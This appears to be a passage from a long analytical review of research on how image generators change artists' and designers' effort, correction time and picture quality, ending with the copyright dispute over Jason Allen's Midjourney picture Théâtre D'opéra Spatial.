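How long a picture is worth correcting depends on how much each extra quarter of an hour improves it. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) measured this by recording artists at work, with and without an image generator, and having experts score the unfinished pictures. With AI, the artists had a much better picture early on, but further work added little and many stopped. The researchers conclude that AI weakens the motivation to do excellent work, but their data fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that people stopped because they had little left to gain.

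### Two pictures in one day

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment remotely in August and September 2024 with 219 people recruited through Chinese social media, a freelancing site and art schools. They call the participants professional illustrators in the abstract, but the average age was 23 and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design.

The illustrators each illustrated two short passages from well-known novels on the same day, with up to 150 minutes for each picture. They all made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 of them, chosen at random, could use Tiamat, a text-to-image model built for Chinese prompts, as much or as little as they liked. They first had half an hour of instruction and practice with it. The other 51, the control group, worked without AI again. People might work faster on a second picture because they have warmed up, or give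 up sooner because they are tired. The control group shows how large such effects are.

Participants got 100 yuan for taking part. Each round also had one prize of 10,000 yuan, two of 5,000 and five of 2,000, and pictures made with and without AI competed for the same prizes. Because the eight prizes went to the top 4% or so of entries, participants had good reason to aim high but little reason to make a middling picture slightly better. They didn't know how many rivals they had.

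The illustrators recorded their screens or drawing tables, and the researchers took a snapshot every 15 minutes of each recording. Twelve judges, all professors or people with at least five years in the industry, scored the snapshots and the finished pictures from 0 to 100. At least five judges scored each image, without knowing who had made it or whether AI was involved. No judge saw two stages of the same picture, so the judges could not reward progress. The researchers then adjusted the scores for differences between judges and between passages.

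### The quality curve

People who used AI had an average score of 53 after 15 minutes. On their first picture, without AI, the same people had needed 60 minutes to reach that average.

After that, the AI pictures improved slowly. Their average gain per 15 minutes was indistinguishable from zero by 60 minutes, whereas the gain without AI stayed above zero until about 120 minutes. The advantage from AI was significant for the first hour but not after 90 minutes. Among people who worked the full 150 minutes, pictures made with and without AI did not differ significantly in quality.

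Chen and colleagues call this shape a mathematical inevitability. If an excellent picture takes the same time with or without AI, a faster start must leave less to gain later. Suppose both kinds of picture end at 75 points after 150 minutes (an invented figure). The AI user reaches 53 points after 15 minutes, then gains the last 22 points at about 2.4 per quarter-hour. Someone without AI reaches 53 points after an hour, then gains about 3.7 per quarter-hour. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on both pictures ending at the same level. A tool that was as good at finishing pictures as at starting them would also raise the final score.

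The later part of the curve is based on fewer people, because the others had stopped by then. Chen and colleagues split the participants into those who had finished their first picture early and those who had taken longer, and found a similar curve in both halves. This makes it less likely that the curve flattened only because different people were left. They also filled in each missing score with the person's last one, but this check is weaker because it assumes that people who stopped would have gained nothing by continuing, which is what it was supposed to test.

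### Time saved and quality gained

People with access to AI spent 24 minutes less on their second picture than the control group (p < 0.001). This average includes the roughly one-fifth who had access but never used it. If access didn't change how long those people took, the people who used AI saved about 30 minutes, roughly the length of the training session. Most people worked up to the time limit without AI, and many still did with it, but finishing times then also peaked at around 60 minutes.

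Average quality was 0.15 standard deviations higher with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the result is consistent with either a worthwhile improvement or none. Illustrators produced fewer poor pictures and more good ones with AI, which seems to conflict with the "mediocrity trap" in the paper's subtitle.

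Of the people offered AI, 77% spent less time on the second picture than on the first, and 36% got a lower score. The published percentages give this breakdown:

| | Higher quality | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | 47% | 30% |
| More time | 17% | 6% |

Chen and colleagues say that for the 36%, the harm to motivation outweighed the tool's direct benefit, but the figure isn't enough to show this, because an artist's score varies a good deal from one picture to the next even without AI. In the control group, the correlation between people's first and second scores was only 0.43. If AI raised everybody's expected score by 0.15 standard deviations and the scores followed a bell curve, about 44% of people would still do worse on their second picture by chance.

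It is also unclear whether the lower scores came from stopping early. Of the people whose quality fell, 83% had spent less time than before, but so had 73% of those whose quality rose. Chance could easily produce this gap in groups of this size. Among pictures made with AI, final quality did not detectably correlate with time spent (p = 0.8). Without AI, ten more minutes was associated with a score about 0.3 points higher (p = 0.03). These correlations are only suggestive, since people who are struggling may work longer, but they give little support to the abstract's statement that a significant number of professionals "sacrificed the final quality to save time".

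### When people stopped

To see what made people stop, Chen and colleagues estimated how the chance of stopping depended on recent progress. In each quarter of an hour,

$$P(\text{stop}) = a - 0.003\,g$$

where $g$ is the number of points the picture gained in the previous 15 minutes and $a$ is the chance of stopping after no gain at all. If the gain is 10 points lower, the chance of stopping is 3 percentage points higher. The slope was the same in both groups and for both pictures. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that people applied the same rule throughout and stopped earlier with AI because their pictures had stopped improving.

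If so, AI changed the returns on effort but not people's attitude to it. Economists would expect this. The effort formula from the copying experiment also predicts that a better tool can mean less effort, and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, models Midjourney users by assuming that they stop when no further prompt seems worthwhile.

The slope was the same, but the constant $a$ was not:

| Group | First picture | Second picture |
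|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Offered AI for the second picture | 0.101 | 0.172 |

These constants matter more than the slope. By the formula, someone without AI whose picture has just gained 10 points has a 7.1% chance of stopping in the next quarter of an hour. Someone with access to AI whose picture has gained nothing has a 17.2% chance. The lower gain accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points between them, and the higher constant for the other 7. On these estimates, people offered AI were more likely to stop even when their pictures were improving just as fast.

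That could be the loss of motivation the researchers have in mind, or it could be satisfaction. A person who has made no progress in the last 15 minutes has more reason to stop with a good picture than with a half-finished one, and after an hour the AI pictures were better. Chen and colleagues noticed a few people, mostly using AI, who stopped just after a large gain, as if they had reached a target. People offered AI may also have been more tired, because the training session made their day half an hour longer.

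The constants have large standard errors, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points that remains after subtracting the small rise in the control group could well be chance. The slope is probably too small, because each gain is the difference between two scores from different judges and therefore contains a lot of noise, which makes the effect look weaker than it is. People may have responded to progress more strongly than the formula suggests.

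### Weaker motivation or a sensible decision

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "motivation". Chen and colleagues infer it from the slope of the quality curve, which is how much the image improves with extra work. Most readers will take it to mean how much the person cares, but an illustrator can stop because the image is good enough and still care about it.

The university's own account of the study, *Artists' Dilemma* (HKU Bulletin, 2026), comes close to the simpler reading. It calls stopping at 60 minutes "a rational trade-off", but also quotes Jie Gong, one of the researchers, as saying that AI encourages people to settle for "good enough". Both can be true, because an artist who stops at a sensible point may still disappoint a client who wants the best possible picture. In that case, paying for quality may help more than appealing to the artist's professional pride.

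An experiment can show that AI reduces motivation itself only if it holds the reward for effort constant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did this with arithmetic and reading questions. Some participants had a chatbot for the early questions and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three questions. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a question was a fair sign of giving up. In the first experiment, people who had just lost the chatbot skipped 20% of the questions, compared with 11% for the others. The difference was not significant in a larger repeat that fixed a flaw in how the researchers had excluded participants (10% and 7%), but it was significant with reading questions (8% and 1%).

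In a study of about 3,500 people doing office writing tasks, intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% when people switched from working with ChatGPT to working without it (Fortune, 2025).

There is some evidence that using AI makes people less willing to persist afterwards, at least for a few minutes and on tasks with words and numbers. The experiment with illustrators can't confirm or contradict this, because everyone who used AI did so for their last picture of the day. It would have been a much better test if the same artists had then drawn a third picture by hand.

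### What a flat curve says about correction

For someone who wants a particular picture, the last 90 minutes of the curve matter most. The generator produced a respectable illustration almost at once, but after that the judges saw little improvement in the average picture, however long its maker kept working. This is consistent with the tool being good at starting pictures but bad at correcting them. *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (2026) similarly describes image tools in general as "less suited for refinement tasks", in which designers adjust a picture to match their intent.

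But quality scores could stay flat as illustrators spent more time for several reasons. One illustrator might spend an hour prompting for a different hand position and get a new face each time. Another might abandon a finished picture, try a new idea, and end with something equally good. A third might paint over the generated picture in Photoshop until the heroine looked exactly as imagined, but earn no extra points because the judges had never imagined her that way. The judges scored quality, and Chen and colleagues report no measure of how close the pictures came to what the illustrators intended. The pictures may therefore have kept getting closer to those intentions even though their quality scores stayed flat.

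Chen and colleagues suggest that later work with AI consists of adjusting details and exploring ideas, which don't necessarily improve quality, but they didn't test this explanation. The paper doesn't separate time spent on prompting from time spent on post-editing, or count rounds. The recordings should contain this information, so someone could still extract it.

Lin's study uses logs of 1.16 million prompts that 500 regular users sent to Midjourney, grouped into sessions of closely related prompts. Within a session, prompts tended to get longer and more similar to the final one, as one would expect from people correcting towards a goal. Lin estimates that for landscapes, users would need about four times as many prompts if they had to write them all before seeing any pictures.

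Yet the median session contained a single prompt. The mean was 12 because a few sessions, probably automated, had more than 10,000 prompts. Researchers can't tell from a log whether a person who stopped after one prompt was happy with the picture or had given up. Lin also left out clicks on the buttons under each picture and had no record of work in other software, so the count misses some of the correction. To explain the illustrators' curve, researchers would need the prompts, the manual edits and the person's opinion of the picture, all from the same session.

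AI users' scores on their two pictures had a correlation of just 0.13, compared with 0.43 in the control group. Chen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that drawing skill matters less once the generator does most of the drawing. Luck may also matter more, because the seed and the model's default style determine much of what the illustrator has to work with. The researchers found that AI didn't make the pictures more alike, but they compared one-sentence captions written by a model, so two pictures with different subjects and the same glossy finish would count as different.

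### Who is missing from the curve

The experiment compared time and final quality between randomly assigned groups. The quality curve is weaker evidence because it includes only people who chose to use AI. About 79% of those offered it did, and age and field of study affected the choice. People who expected the tool to help them were presumably keener to try it, so the early jump might be smaller for illustrators whose employers require it. A liking for shortcuts could also make people more likely both to use AI and to stop early. But among people who declined AI and in the control group, the curve was much the same for both pictures, so practice and tiredness don't explain the change.

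Of the 219 participants, 146 had a usable recording. The other third had none because of technical problems, corrupted files or a failure to record. If recordings failed equally often in every group, the AI curve is based on about 88 people.

Participants with and without recordings were similar in most respects, but their average ages differed by 2.4 years. The paper's table shows those with recordings as older, but the overall average age given elsewhere in the paper fits only if the table's two columns are swapped. In that case, younger artists are overrepresented in the curve. Age matters because older participants may have had firmer habits and a clearer idea of what they wanted, and so more to correct.

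The generator is also old. In 2024, people mostly corrected a generated picture by rewording the prompt, which produced a different picture, or by masking an area or painting by hand. Editing tools that change one thing on request have since become much more dependable, and the best completed nearly all of the ten-edit sequences described earlier. With such a tool, quality might well keep rising after the first hour, or it might start so high that people stop after ten minutes.

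### Later experiments

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. Hou, Wang and colleagues came closest in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, which separated having ideas from carrying them out. They asked 120 working designers to make an advertisement for a farm product and gave them Midjourney V6.1 for the ideas stage, the execution stage, both or neither. Three experts rated the work at the end of each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity, on scales from 1 to 7.

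AI at the ideas stage raised novelty by about 2.7 points. Designers who had it only at that stage then improved about 1.1 points less than the control group during execution, so their lead shrank to roughly 1.6 points. This is another case of AI users starting ahead and then improving more slowly, but here they still finished ahead.

Designers who used AI only for execution, however, took almost 15 minutes longer than designers who never had it. They also made more revisions (16.3 against 13.0), and their work was not significantly more creative. In an earlier experiment with 192 students and an older model, design students also took longer when they had AI only for execution, while students from other fields took no longer and did more creative work.

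Hou and colleagues attribute this to "expertise fixation": experts cling to their usual methods and struggle to fit the generator into them. But the revisions could just as well be corrections, since a trained designer sees more faults in a generated picture and has to fix any that the generator can't. We can't tell from the number of revisions which explanation is right. The illustrators saved time and these designers didn't, probably because drawing a scene from a novel by hand takes hours, so a generator has much more manual work to replace.

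Studies of other kinds of design and writing also give mixed results. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial of Figma Make, which turns prompts into screen designs, found that product managers finished faster but found no significant overall time saving for product designers. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write one story without AI and then a second with ChatGPT. Total time fell by 36%, although editing time rose, and some of the saving may have come from practice. Stories were weakest when students could only accept or reject what the model wrote, but those students took about as long as the ones who kept more control, so time spent doesn't explain the lower quality in that experiment.

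People will also spend many hours correcting images when the job requires it. *Beyond Generation* (2026) describes a professional picture book with 15 illustrations, for which an AI workflow cut production from 2,163 hours to 320. Finishing the pictures by hand took 235 of the 320 hours, nearly 16 hours per illustration.

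## Designers at work: an observed hour and reports from paid jobs

*When Designers Sweat* (Cavallin and Spagnol, 2026) recorded 16 professional designers for an hour each and marked when each person was prompting, sketching, using ordinary software or pausing. The experiment with illustrators tracked how good the pictures were, but not what people did between snapshots. Nobody seems to have published anything this detailed about paid jobs, where the evidence comes mostly from surveys by a company that sells AI tools and from what freelancers and advertisers have told journalists.

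### An hour to design a blender

The designers had 60 minutes to invent a new hand blender and produce three pictures of it: a general view, a technical detail, and a view of a hand using it. They worked on their own laptops with the AI tools they preferred. The researchers recruited only people who already used AI regularly and thought it relevant to design. The brief named no brand or customer, so the designers had to decide for themselves what the blender should be like.

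Like the mascot, the blender had to stay the same from one picture to the next. One designer couldn't "create coherent images between views", and another called this "still too complicated to do". A third generated pictures with Adobe's Firefly and then repaired the hands in Photoshop. One designer's prompt specified Midjourney 6.1, which dates from 2024. Current models that accept several reference pictures would probably do better.

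Cavallin and Spagnol call it a "communication loop" when someone keeps changing a prompt to get the result they want. Loops occurred only when designers were generating images, never when discussing ideas with ChatGPT. Four designers had none and two had five or more. Some loops lasted 20 to 40 seconds and others several minutes. Designers with many loops were visibly frustrated and often switched tools partway through.

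Of the studies covered here, this one involved the closest observation, but the paper doesn't report the total time each person spent in correction loops. That total could be calculated from the recordings. Five loops would take about two or three minutes of the hour if they were short, or fifteen minutes if each lasted three.

Only two of the 16 designers spent more than five minutes on final refinement. Most of the group were still developing the concept when the time ran out. In a paid job, they would presumably have gone on to fix the details, so the observed hour probably leaves out much of the correction that a client would need.

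The designers' average satisfaction rating was 3.69 out of 5 before the task and 2.73 after it, but the two ratings are not directly comparable because the question changed. Beforehand, they rated the statement "Overall, I am satisfied with the results I obtain using AI", which covers their use of AI in general. Afterwards, they rated "I am satisfied with the final concepts", which covers only the blender they had designed in an hour. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the drop is too large to be chance, but the change of wording and the time limit could easily account for it.

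The researchers tested for changes only in groups of questions, and found no significant change in any of the five groups. The group that included satisfaction fell from 3.56 to 3.27 (p = 0.23). Cavallin and Spagnol therefore suggest that the hour resembled the designers' usual experience with AI. A null result from 16 people is too weak to support that conclusion, and they concede elsewhere that the sample may have been too small to detect a real change.

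### Loops and the experts' scores

Three professors with professional design experience scored the final concepts from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality, comfort and rendering quality. Cavallin and Spagnol report that designers with at most one loop had average scores of 4.0 or higher, while those with four or more loops averaged 3.1. They call this a strong negative correlation and describe difficulty communicating with AI as a primary barrier to using it well.

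The paper gives loop counts for only six people, identified by number:

| Designer | Loops | Average score | Main use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| P01 | None | 5.0 | Ideas and images |
| P03 | None | 4.1 | Ideas and checking |
| P11 | None | 3.6 | Ideas and checking |
| P08 | None | 3.2 | Ideas and checking |
| P14 | Five or more | 3.0 | Ideas and images |
| P16 | Five or more | 2.9 | Ideas and images |

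The four designers without loops averaged 3.98, barely above the 3.89 average for all 16. P01 got full marks on everything, and the other three averaged 3.63. Those three mainly used AI to brainstorm or to check whether an idea would work. Loops happened only in image generation, so these designers had little opportunity to get into one.

The two designers with the most loops got the lowest scores. However, P16 was using a free image tool that couldn't continue from an existing picture, which could have caused both the loops and the poor result. A designer with a weak concept might also keep prompting to try to rescue it. Repeated prompting didn't always go with a low score. P15 reworked the same Midjourney prompts many times, with small changes to colour and style, and scored 4.3.

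The paper's abstract refers to "significant correlations", but the paper reports no correlation coefficient or statistical test. It also sorts the designers into three types, including "Fluid Integrators" (few loops, high scores) and "Struggling Iterators" (many loops, low scores). Because it sorts them by both loops and scores, types like these would tend to appear whether or not one affects the other.

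Another comparison conflicts with the paper's own scores. Ten designers used AI for both images and ideas, and five used it mainly for ideas. The first group reportedly scored 1.1 points higher for aesthetic quality but 0.7 points lower for meeting the requirements. However, the paper also says that 13 of the 16 designers scored 5 for meeting the requirements and the others scored 3 or 4. Those scores can't produce a 0.7-point gap, so there is little support for a trade-off between aesthetic quality and meeting the requirements.

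The recordings are good evidence that experienced designers still get stuck when generating images, and that they get stuck much less when using AI to think through an idea, but they are weak evidence that getting stuck lowers the quality of the final design.

### Surveys about finishing work

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), based on an April 2026 survey, has some of the most specific figures on where professionals use AI. Adobe sells Photoshop and the Firefly generators, so it has an interest in the answers, but respondents didn't know which company was asking.

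In the United States, 57.6% of photo professionals reported substantial use of generative AI to remove distractions from backgrounds. Half used it substantially to combine several images, and 45.1% to retouch colour and tone. Only 8.1% used AI much in setting up cameras and lights. Among US video creators, a group that includes hobbyists, 48.6% used generative AI substantially for visual effects.

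These percentages are about people using AI to correct pictures, not about how many AI pictures need correcting. A photographer who uses AI to remove a lamppost counts towards the 57.6%, and so might someone who removes a sixth finger that an AI model drew.

The difference matters because AI seems to have been useful for touch-ups before it was much good at producing a picture someone had imagined. *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (Swift and Chattopadhyay, 2024) analysed 566 forum posts, collected in November 2023, about a Photoshop tool that fills a selected area from a prompt. People liked it for removing blemishes and power lines, and one described it as "30 min work in 30 seconds." They were even more positive about extending a picture beyond its edges. Reactions were mixed when people wanted the tool to create a picture they had in mind, and one wrote of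 making art from nothing, "It's just not there yet."

That makes sense, because a photograph already contains most of what the photographer wants, and the tool only has to add a patch of sky. When someone starts with an empty canvas, the prompt has to describe everything they want. Park and Luckow, who work at BMW, interviewed 16 car designers about using image generators in their daily work. One of their main findings was that the designers needed tools built around visual input because text prompts weren't enough.

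Forum posts are a poor source of time estimates because the people who post are often delighted or annoyed. Surveys have a similar weakness. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), more than 400 creative professionals estimated that AI saved them an average of 17 hours a week. Nearly nine in ten said it was becoming easier to get the results they wanted.

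Seventeen hours is a large saving, since someone who works 40 hours a week would otherwise have needed 57 for the same output. The respondents used AI on a little over 40% of their projects. If those projects also take about 40% of their time, that is 16 hours a week, which would have been 33 without AI. AI would then have to halve the time these projects take, including corrections. It may do so for some people. Respondents may also have compared the seconds it takes to generate a picture with the hours it takes to draw one, and forgotten the time between generating a picture and finishing it. Illustrators in the timed experiment saved 24 minutes on a picture.

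The same survey found that 91% of creative professionals use more than one model on each thing they make. Half choose particular models for particular tasks, which makes sense because editing tools perform unevenly. Nearly half like to compare results from several models. We can't tell from either habit how often the first model failed.

In its June report, Adobe argues that work has shifted from producing first versions to choosing between options, directing and dealing with clients. This may well be right, and it fits what designers say in interviews. But Adobe acknowledges that it has no data on how people's project time is changing, and calls the shift a qualitative pattern.

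In a separate Adobe survey, more than 1,000 AI users saw a picture and wrote a prompt to recreate it. Their main mistake was leaving out important details, which agrees with the copying experiments. The average prompt scored 57 out of 100, according to PPC Land (2026). But Adobe scored the prompts by comparing them with the prompt behind the original picture, so the scores don't measure how closely a new picture would have matched the original.

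The main figure PPC Land reports from that survey is that 91% of marketers abandon AI tasks because of bad prompts. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because a marketer who gave up once could count the same as one who gives up every day.

Another figure comes from a chart in which 30% of respondents report unpredictable output that needs frequent manual correction. The survey behind it doesn't seem to be traceable, so we don't know who answered, what they were making or which other answers they could choose. The 30% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many AI pictures need repair, and no good estimate seems to exist.

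### Freelancers hired to repair AI pictures

In September 2026, the Guardian reported on freelancers whose clients ask them to fix AI output. Guillaud (2026), in *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d'IA*, reports that listings on the marketplace Freelancer.com with phrases such as "AI error" rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Graphic design was the largest category. Upwork, another marketplace, recorded a 70% rise over a year in jobs correcting AI work.

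These are real counts, unlike the survey answers, but they don't measure how often AI pictures go wrong. The listings also cover text and video, and a search for phrases misses clients who just ask for a picture to be retouched. The number of AI pictures has also been growing. If people generate three times as many pictures and the share needing professional repair halves, the number of repair jobs still rises by 50%.

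InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026) retells how a client offered illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI illustrations for a children's book, expecting each to take around 15 minutes. Van Linda charges $65 an hour and turned the job down.

At that rate, $500 pays for 7.7 hours, or a little over half an hour per picture. If each correction had taken 15 minutes, as the client estimated, the whole job would have taken less than four hours and the offer would have been generous. The illustrator thought a correction would take more than twice that long.

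Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, took on a job fixing about 100 AI-generated pictures of humanlike animals for a tarot deck. The animals had extra fingers, and some had two left feet. Fixing one picture in Photoshop could take two to three hours, so the deck would take 200 to 300 hours if every card needed that much work. InternetUA's *Прибиральники ШІ-сміття* (2026) reports that McConnell refuses some jobs, including videos with impossible physics, and told one client that the work was already too sloppy to fix.

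Both men gave untimed estimates from experience. Their jobs are also a biased sample, because a client whose generated picture came out well has no reason to hire anyone to fix it. Two to three hours is therefore plausible for fixing a bad picture that has to look professional, but a poor guide to the average picture. The picture book described earlier, which was documented more systematically, needed far more handwork per illustration.

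Much of this work corrects faults that anybody can see. A tarot reader can notice a second left foot without knowing what the client imagined. But if the client also thinks the animal on the card has the wrong expression, the freelancer has to learn that separately, starting from a picture that misrepresents what the client wanted. Other jobs involve technical repairs rather than the picture's content. Lisa, a designer in Spain who used to create logos and packaging, now gets requests to sharpen blurry AI images for printing and to turn flawed mock-ups into usable files.

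Freelancers repeatedly complain about low offers, which Southern (2026) identifies as their main objection in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. Lisa has lost 60% to 70% of her annual income, partly because repair jobs pay little and partly because she gets fewer commissions for original work. Clients see a picture that looks nearly finished and assume that little work remains. That is often true when a patch of background is missing, but when the same child has to have the same face in 15 illustrations, redrawing them may be quicker than repairing them.

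In *Design roles are changing*, May (2026) fears that moving from creating to finishing erodes a fundamental part of being a designer. This is an opinion that the marketplaces' figures can't confirm or refute. In Adobe's job data, US postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, but Adobe changed its data source between the two dates, so even that small rise is uncertain.

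### Seventy thousand clips for an advertisement

The best-known production figure comes from a video, Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement. A team of five AI specialists worked through more than 70,000 generated clips in 30 days, according to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025). The team first generated still images, then animated them with other models. Colour adjustments and what the company called "quick clean-up" followed.

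Divided evenly, this is about 470 clips per specialist per day, or roughly one a minute over eight hours. That is too fast to study each clip, decide what is wrong and write a better prompt, so the team must have generated clips in large batches and rejected most of them at a glance. This is closer to selecting from finished clips than to the process in the blender study, in which designers repeatedly changed a prompt and waited.

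The 70,000 clips can't be turned into a failure rate because the published accounts don't give the number that ended up in the advertisement or the number of rejected clips that were faulty. An editor who has ten good shots of a seal watching a lorry uses one and drops nine. Generated clips also cost less than filmed ones, so a team has less reason to stop once it has something usable.

The number of people is also unclear. *Coke's New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff and 70,000 AI-Generated Clips* (Landymore) reports a team of 100 rather than five, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. Both figures can be right if the 100 includes everyone on the project and the five are only the AI specialists. But multiplying five people by 30 days would probably greatly underestimate the labour that went into the advertisement.

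The clip count comes from Coca-Cola's own making-of video. The company presented the number as evidence of care, and critics of the advertisement used it as evidence of waste. Neither interpretation has much support without a record of why the team rejected each clip. Still images need less of this selection because they have no movement that can go wrong.

### Repair or exploration

Many designers would object to counting all these attempts as correction, because a rejected attempt may help them work out what they want when they don't yet know. In Adobe's *Why creative friction can lead to better outcomes* (2026), based on interviews from May 2025, creative professionals say that the effort of developing an idea makes the result theirs. The article also cites a warning in guidelines from Parsons School of Design that AI tools can remove the wrong turns that lead to discoveries.

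In the blender study, P15, the designer who kept changing the colour and style of the Midjourney pictures, described the program as "an interactive moodboard" and put the names of famous designers into prompts to see what came out. Cavallin and Spagnol treat this as persistence towards a result, but P15 could just as well have been trying out styles. Their definition of a loop assumes that the designer already has a desired output, and it isn't clear that P15 did.

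In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) had 24 people make posters on themes such as spending less time on phones. None had formal training in art or design, and 21 had computing backgrounds. Each person used ChatGPT in one session and a system called HAICo in another. Both systems used the same language model and the same OpenAI image generators.

HAICo separates looking for ideas from improving a picture. It first shows a grid of short idea cards with small pictures, taken from areas as remote as mythology and internet jokes. The user picks one, edits it or adds their own, and only then generates a poster. To change the poster, the user types a request, such as to make the students in the background do something more fun. The system breaks the request into a few named choices, each with a menu of options, and waits for the user to decide before it draws.

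The researchers used the screen recordings to count how many distinct ideas each person turned into pictures and how many times they prompted for changes to each idea.

| Average per person | ChatGPT | HAICo |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tried as pictures | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Prompts for changes, per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |

Multiplying the two rows gives roughly six prompts for changes with ChatGPT and four and a half with HAICo. Adding the first picture of each idea brings the totals to about eight and seven and a half. Someone who counted only rounds would conclude that the two systems required almost the same amount of work. But with ChatGPT about a quarter of the rounds started a new idea, compared with nearly 40% with HAICo. (HAICo users could also get several pictures from one prompt by choosing different options, so their true number of rounds may be higher.)

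The objection is partly right, because these people had no finished poster in mind at the start and some of their rounds were plainly exploration. But most rounds reworked an existing picture, including about three quarters of the rounds with an ordinary chat system. If designers behave similarly, a large number of rounds is poor evidence of wide exploration. It may mean that someone has become attached to the first decent picture, which the researchers call fixation.

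People may rework a picture to correct it or to explore new ideas, and the study didn't classify prompts by purpose. The interviews suggest that participants were often making corrections. Ten of the 24 called ChatGPT's changes unpredictable. Some said it altered things they wanted to keep, some that it ignored specific instructions, and some that they had to describe the whole picture again. One resorted to writing "do not change the previous elements, only add".

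Results from HAICo's menus suggest the opposite. The system set each menu to the option it rated closest to the request, yet people changed at least one setting in about 75% of refinements. The system may have chosen badly, or people may have typed a vague request, seen the alternatives and found one they liked better. Seven participants said the options had suggested directions they wouldn't have considered. One asked for Mexican-style art, saw Aztec style on the menu and chose it.

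Five raters judged the HAICo posters more original (an average of 3.22 out of 5, compared with 2.41) but not significantly more effective at promoting the behaviour. The higher originality doesn't prove that exploring more is better, since HAICo supplied many of the ideas. Two participants felt they had guided and selected the system's ideas instead of having their own. Participants also said ChatGPT was still useful when they knew what they wanted, as someone working from a client's approved sketch usually does.

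Other rounds neither repair anything nor teach the person anything. Sanchit Sawaria, an art director interviewed for It's Nice That's *The productivity paradox* (2025), says that getting another version is so easy that it "encourages never stopping". When people don't know what they want and keep pressing the button anyway, he says, "it starts to feel like a slot machine." An observer might well record this as exploration, since the person is trying many versions.

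Screen recordings alone can't show whether a designer is correcting an image to match the original idea or changing the idea itself. The prompt "make the handle thinner" could come from a designer who always wanted a thin handle or from one who has just noticed that this one looks heavy. Researchers could have designers write down what they want before generating the first picture, then note before each new prompt whether the change was on that list. Nobody seems to have done this with people on a paid job, where a client may accept paying for a designer to explore but is less likely to accept paying for the tenth attempt at the same handle.

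## The 624 prompts behind Théâtre D'opéra Spatial, and the law's test of control

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* shows robed figures in a vast hall, looking through a round opening at a bright landscape. In 2022 it won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen says he needed at least 624 Midjourney prompts to make the picture. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and the dispute is over whether prompting repeatedly and then accepting a result counts as controlling what the picture looks like.

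### How Allen made it

Most of what is known comes from Allen's letters to the U.S. Copyright Office, quoted in the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Midjourney produced a grid of four pictures for each prompt, so 624 prompts would have given Allen at least 2,496 pictures. He picked one, had Midjourney make four variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then enlarged the picture in Midjourney, fixed flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

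Nobody can check the count or see how the prompts changed, because Allen has kept them secret. He said disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick. He described only what they covered, such as the subject, tone, composition, use of colour and "style/era". Allen's lawyer told the Office that the accepted picture was similar to what Allen had intended, which suggests Allen had at least a rough idea beforehand. But without the prompts, we can't tell how many of the 624 corrected a picture and how many tried out a new idea.

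### What the Review Board refused

Allen applied to the US Copyright Office in September 2022 to register the whole picture, without mentioning AI. The Office had learned from press coverage that he used Midjourney, and asked for details. The examiner agreed that Allen had "added new creative authorship" with his edits and offered to consider registration if he limited the claim to his own contribution, but he declined. The Office refused the application and two requests to reconsider. IP Update's *Tragic Ending* (2023) summarises the second of those refusals, which the Office's Review Board issued on 5 September 2023.

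The Board ruled on a fairly narrow ground. According to the passages quoted in the brief, the picture contained more than a "de minimis" (trivial) amount of AI-generated content, which applicants must disclaim, and Allen refused to. The Board didn't find the picture unoriginal. It left open whether the Photoshop work deserved protection, and said Allen could file a new application to argue the point.

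The Board required the disclaimer because it thought Allen had not controlled the underlying picture. It reasoned that he had only supplied the text, and that Midjourney does not treat text as direct instructions. The Board attributed most of the visual detail to outside factors such as the training data and the starting noise.

With a disclaimer, Allen's registration would have covered little more than the retouching, far less than he wanted, because the subjects, poses, composition and lighting hardly changed between Midjourney's picture and the final one.

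### Chance in painting and photography

The U.S. Copyright Office gave its general argument in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control to make them authors of the output.

Copyright protects expression, the particular form an idea takes. In 1989 the Supreme Court said that an author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". That case concerned a sculpture, and an appeals court had already held that commissioning the work and giving the sculptor detailed suggestions did not amount to authorship. In another case, a man who had a printer combine several maps to his exact specification could be the author, because the printer's work was mechanical. On this view, Allen's claim depends on whether Midjourney is more like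 the sculptor or the printer.

Critics object that artists have always used chance. Some comments to the Office gave the example of Jackson Pollock, who couldn't foresee where every drop of paint would land. A wildlife photographer may leave a camera running without knowing which animal will walk past. In a 1951 case about engravings, a court suggested that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the resulting slip and claim copyright in it.

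The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of the paint, and that the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. The issue, it says, is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome." The slip came from the engraver's own hand.

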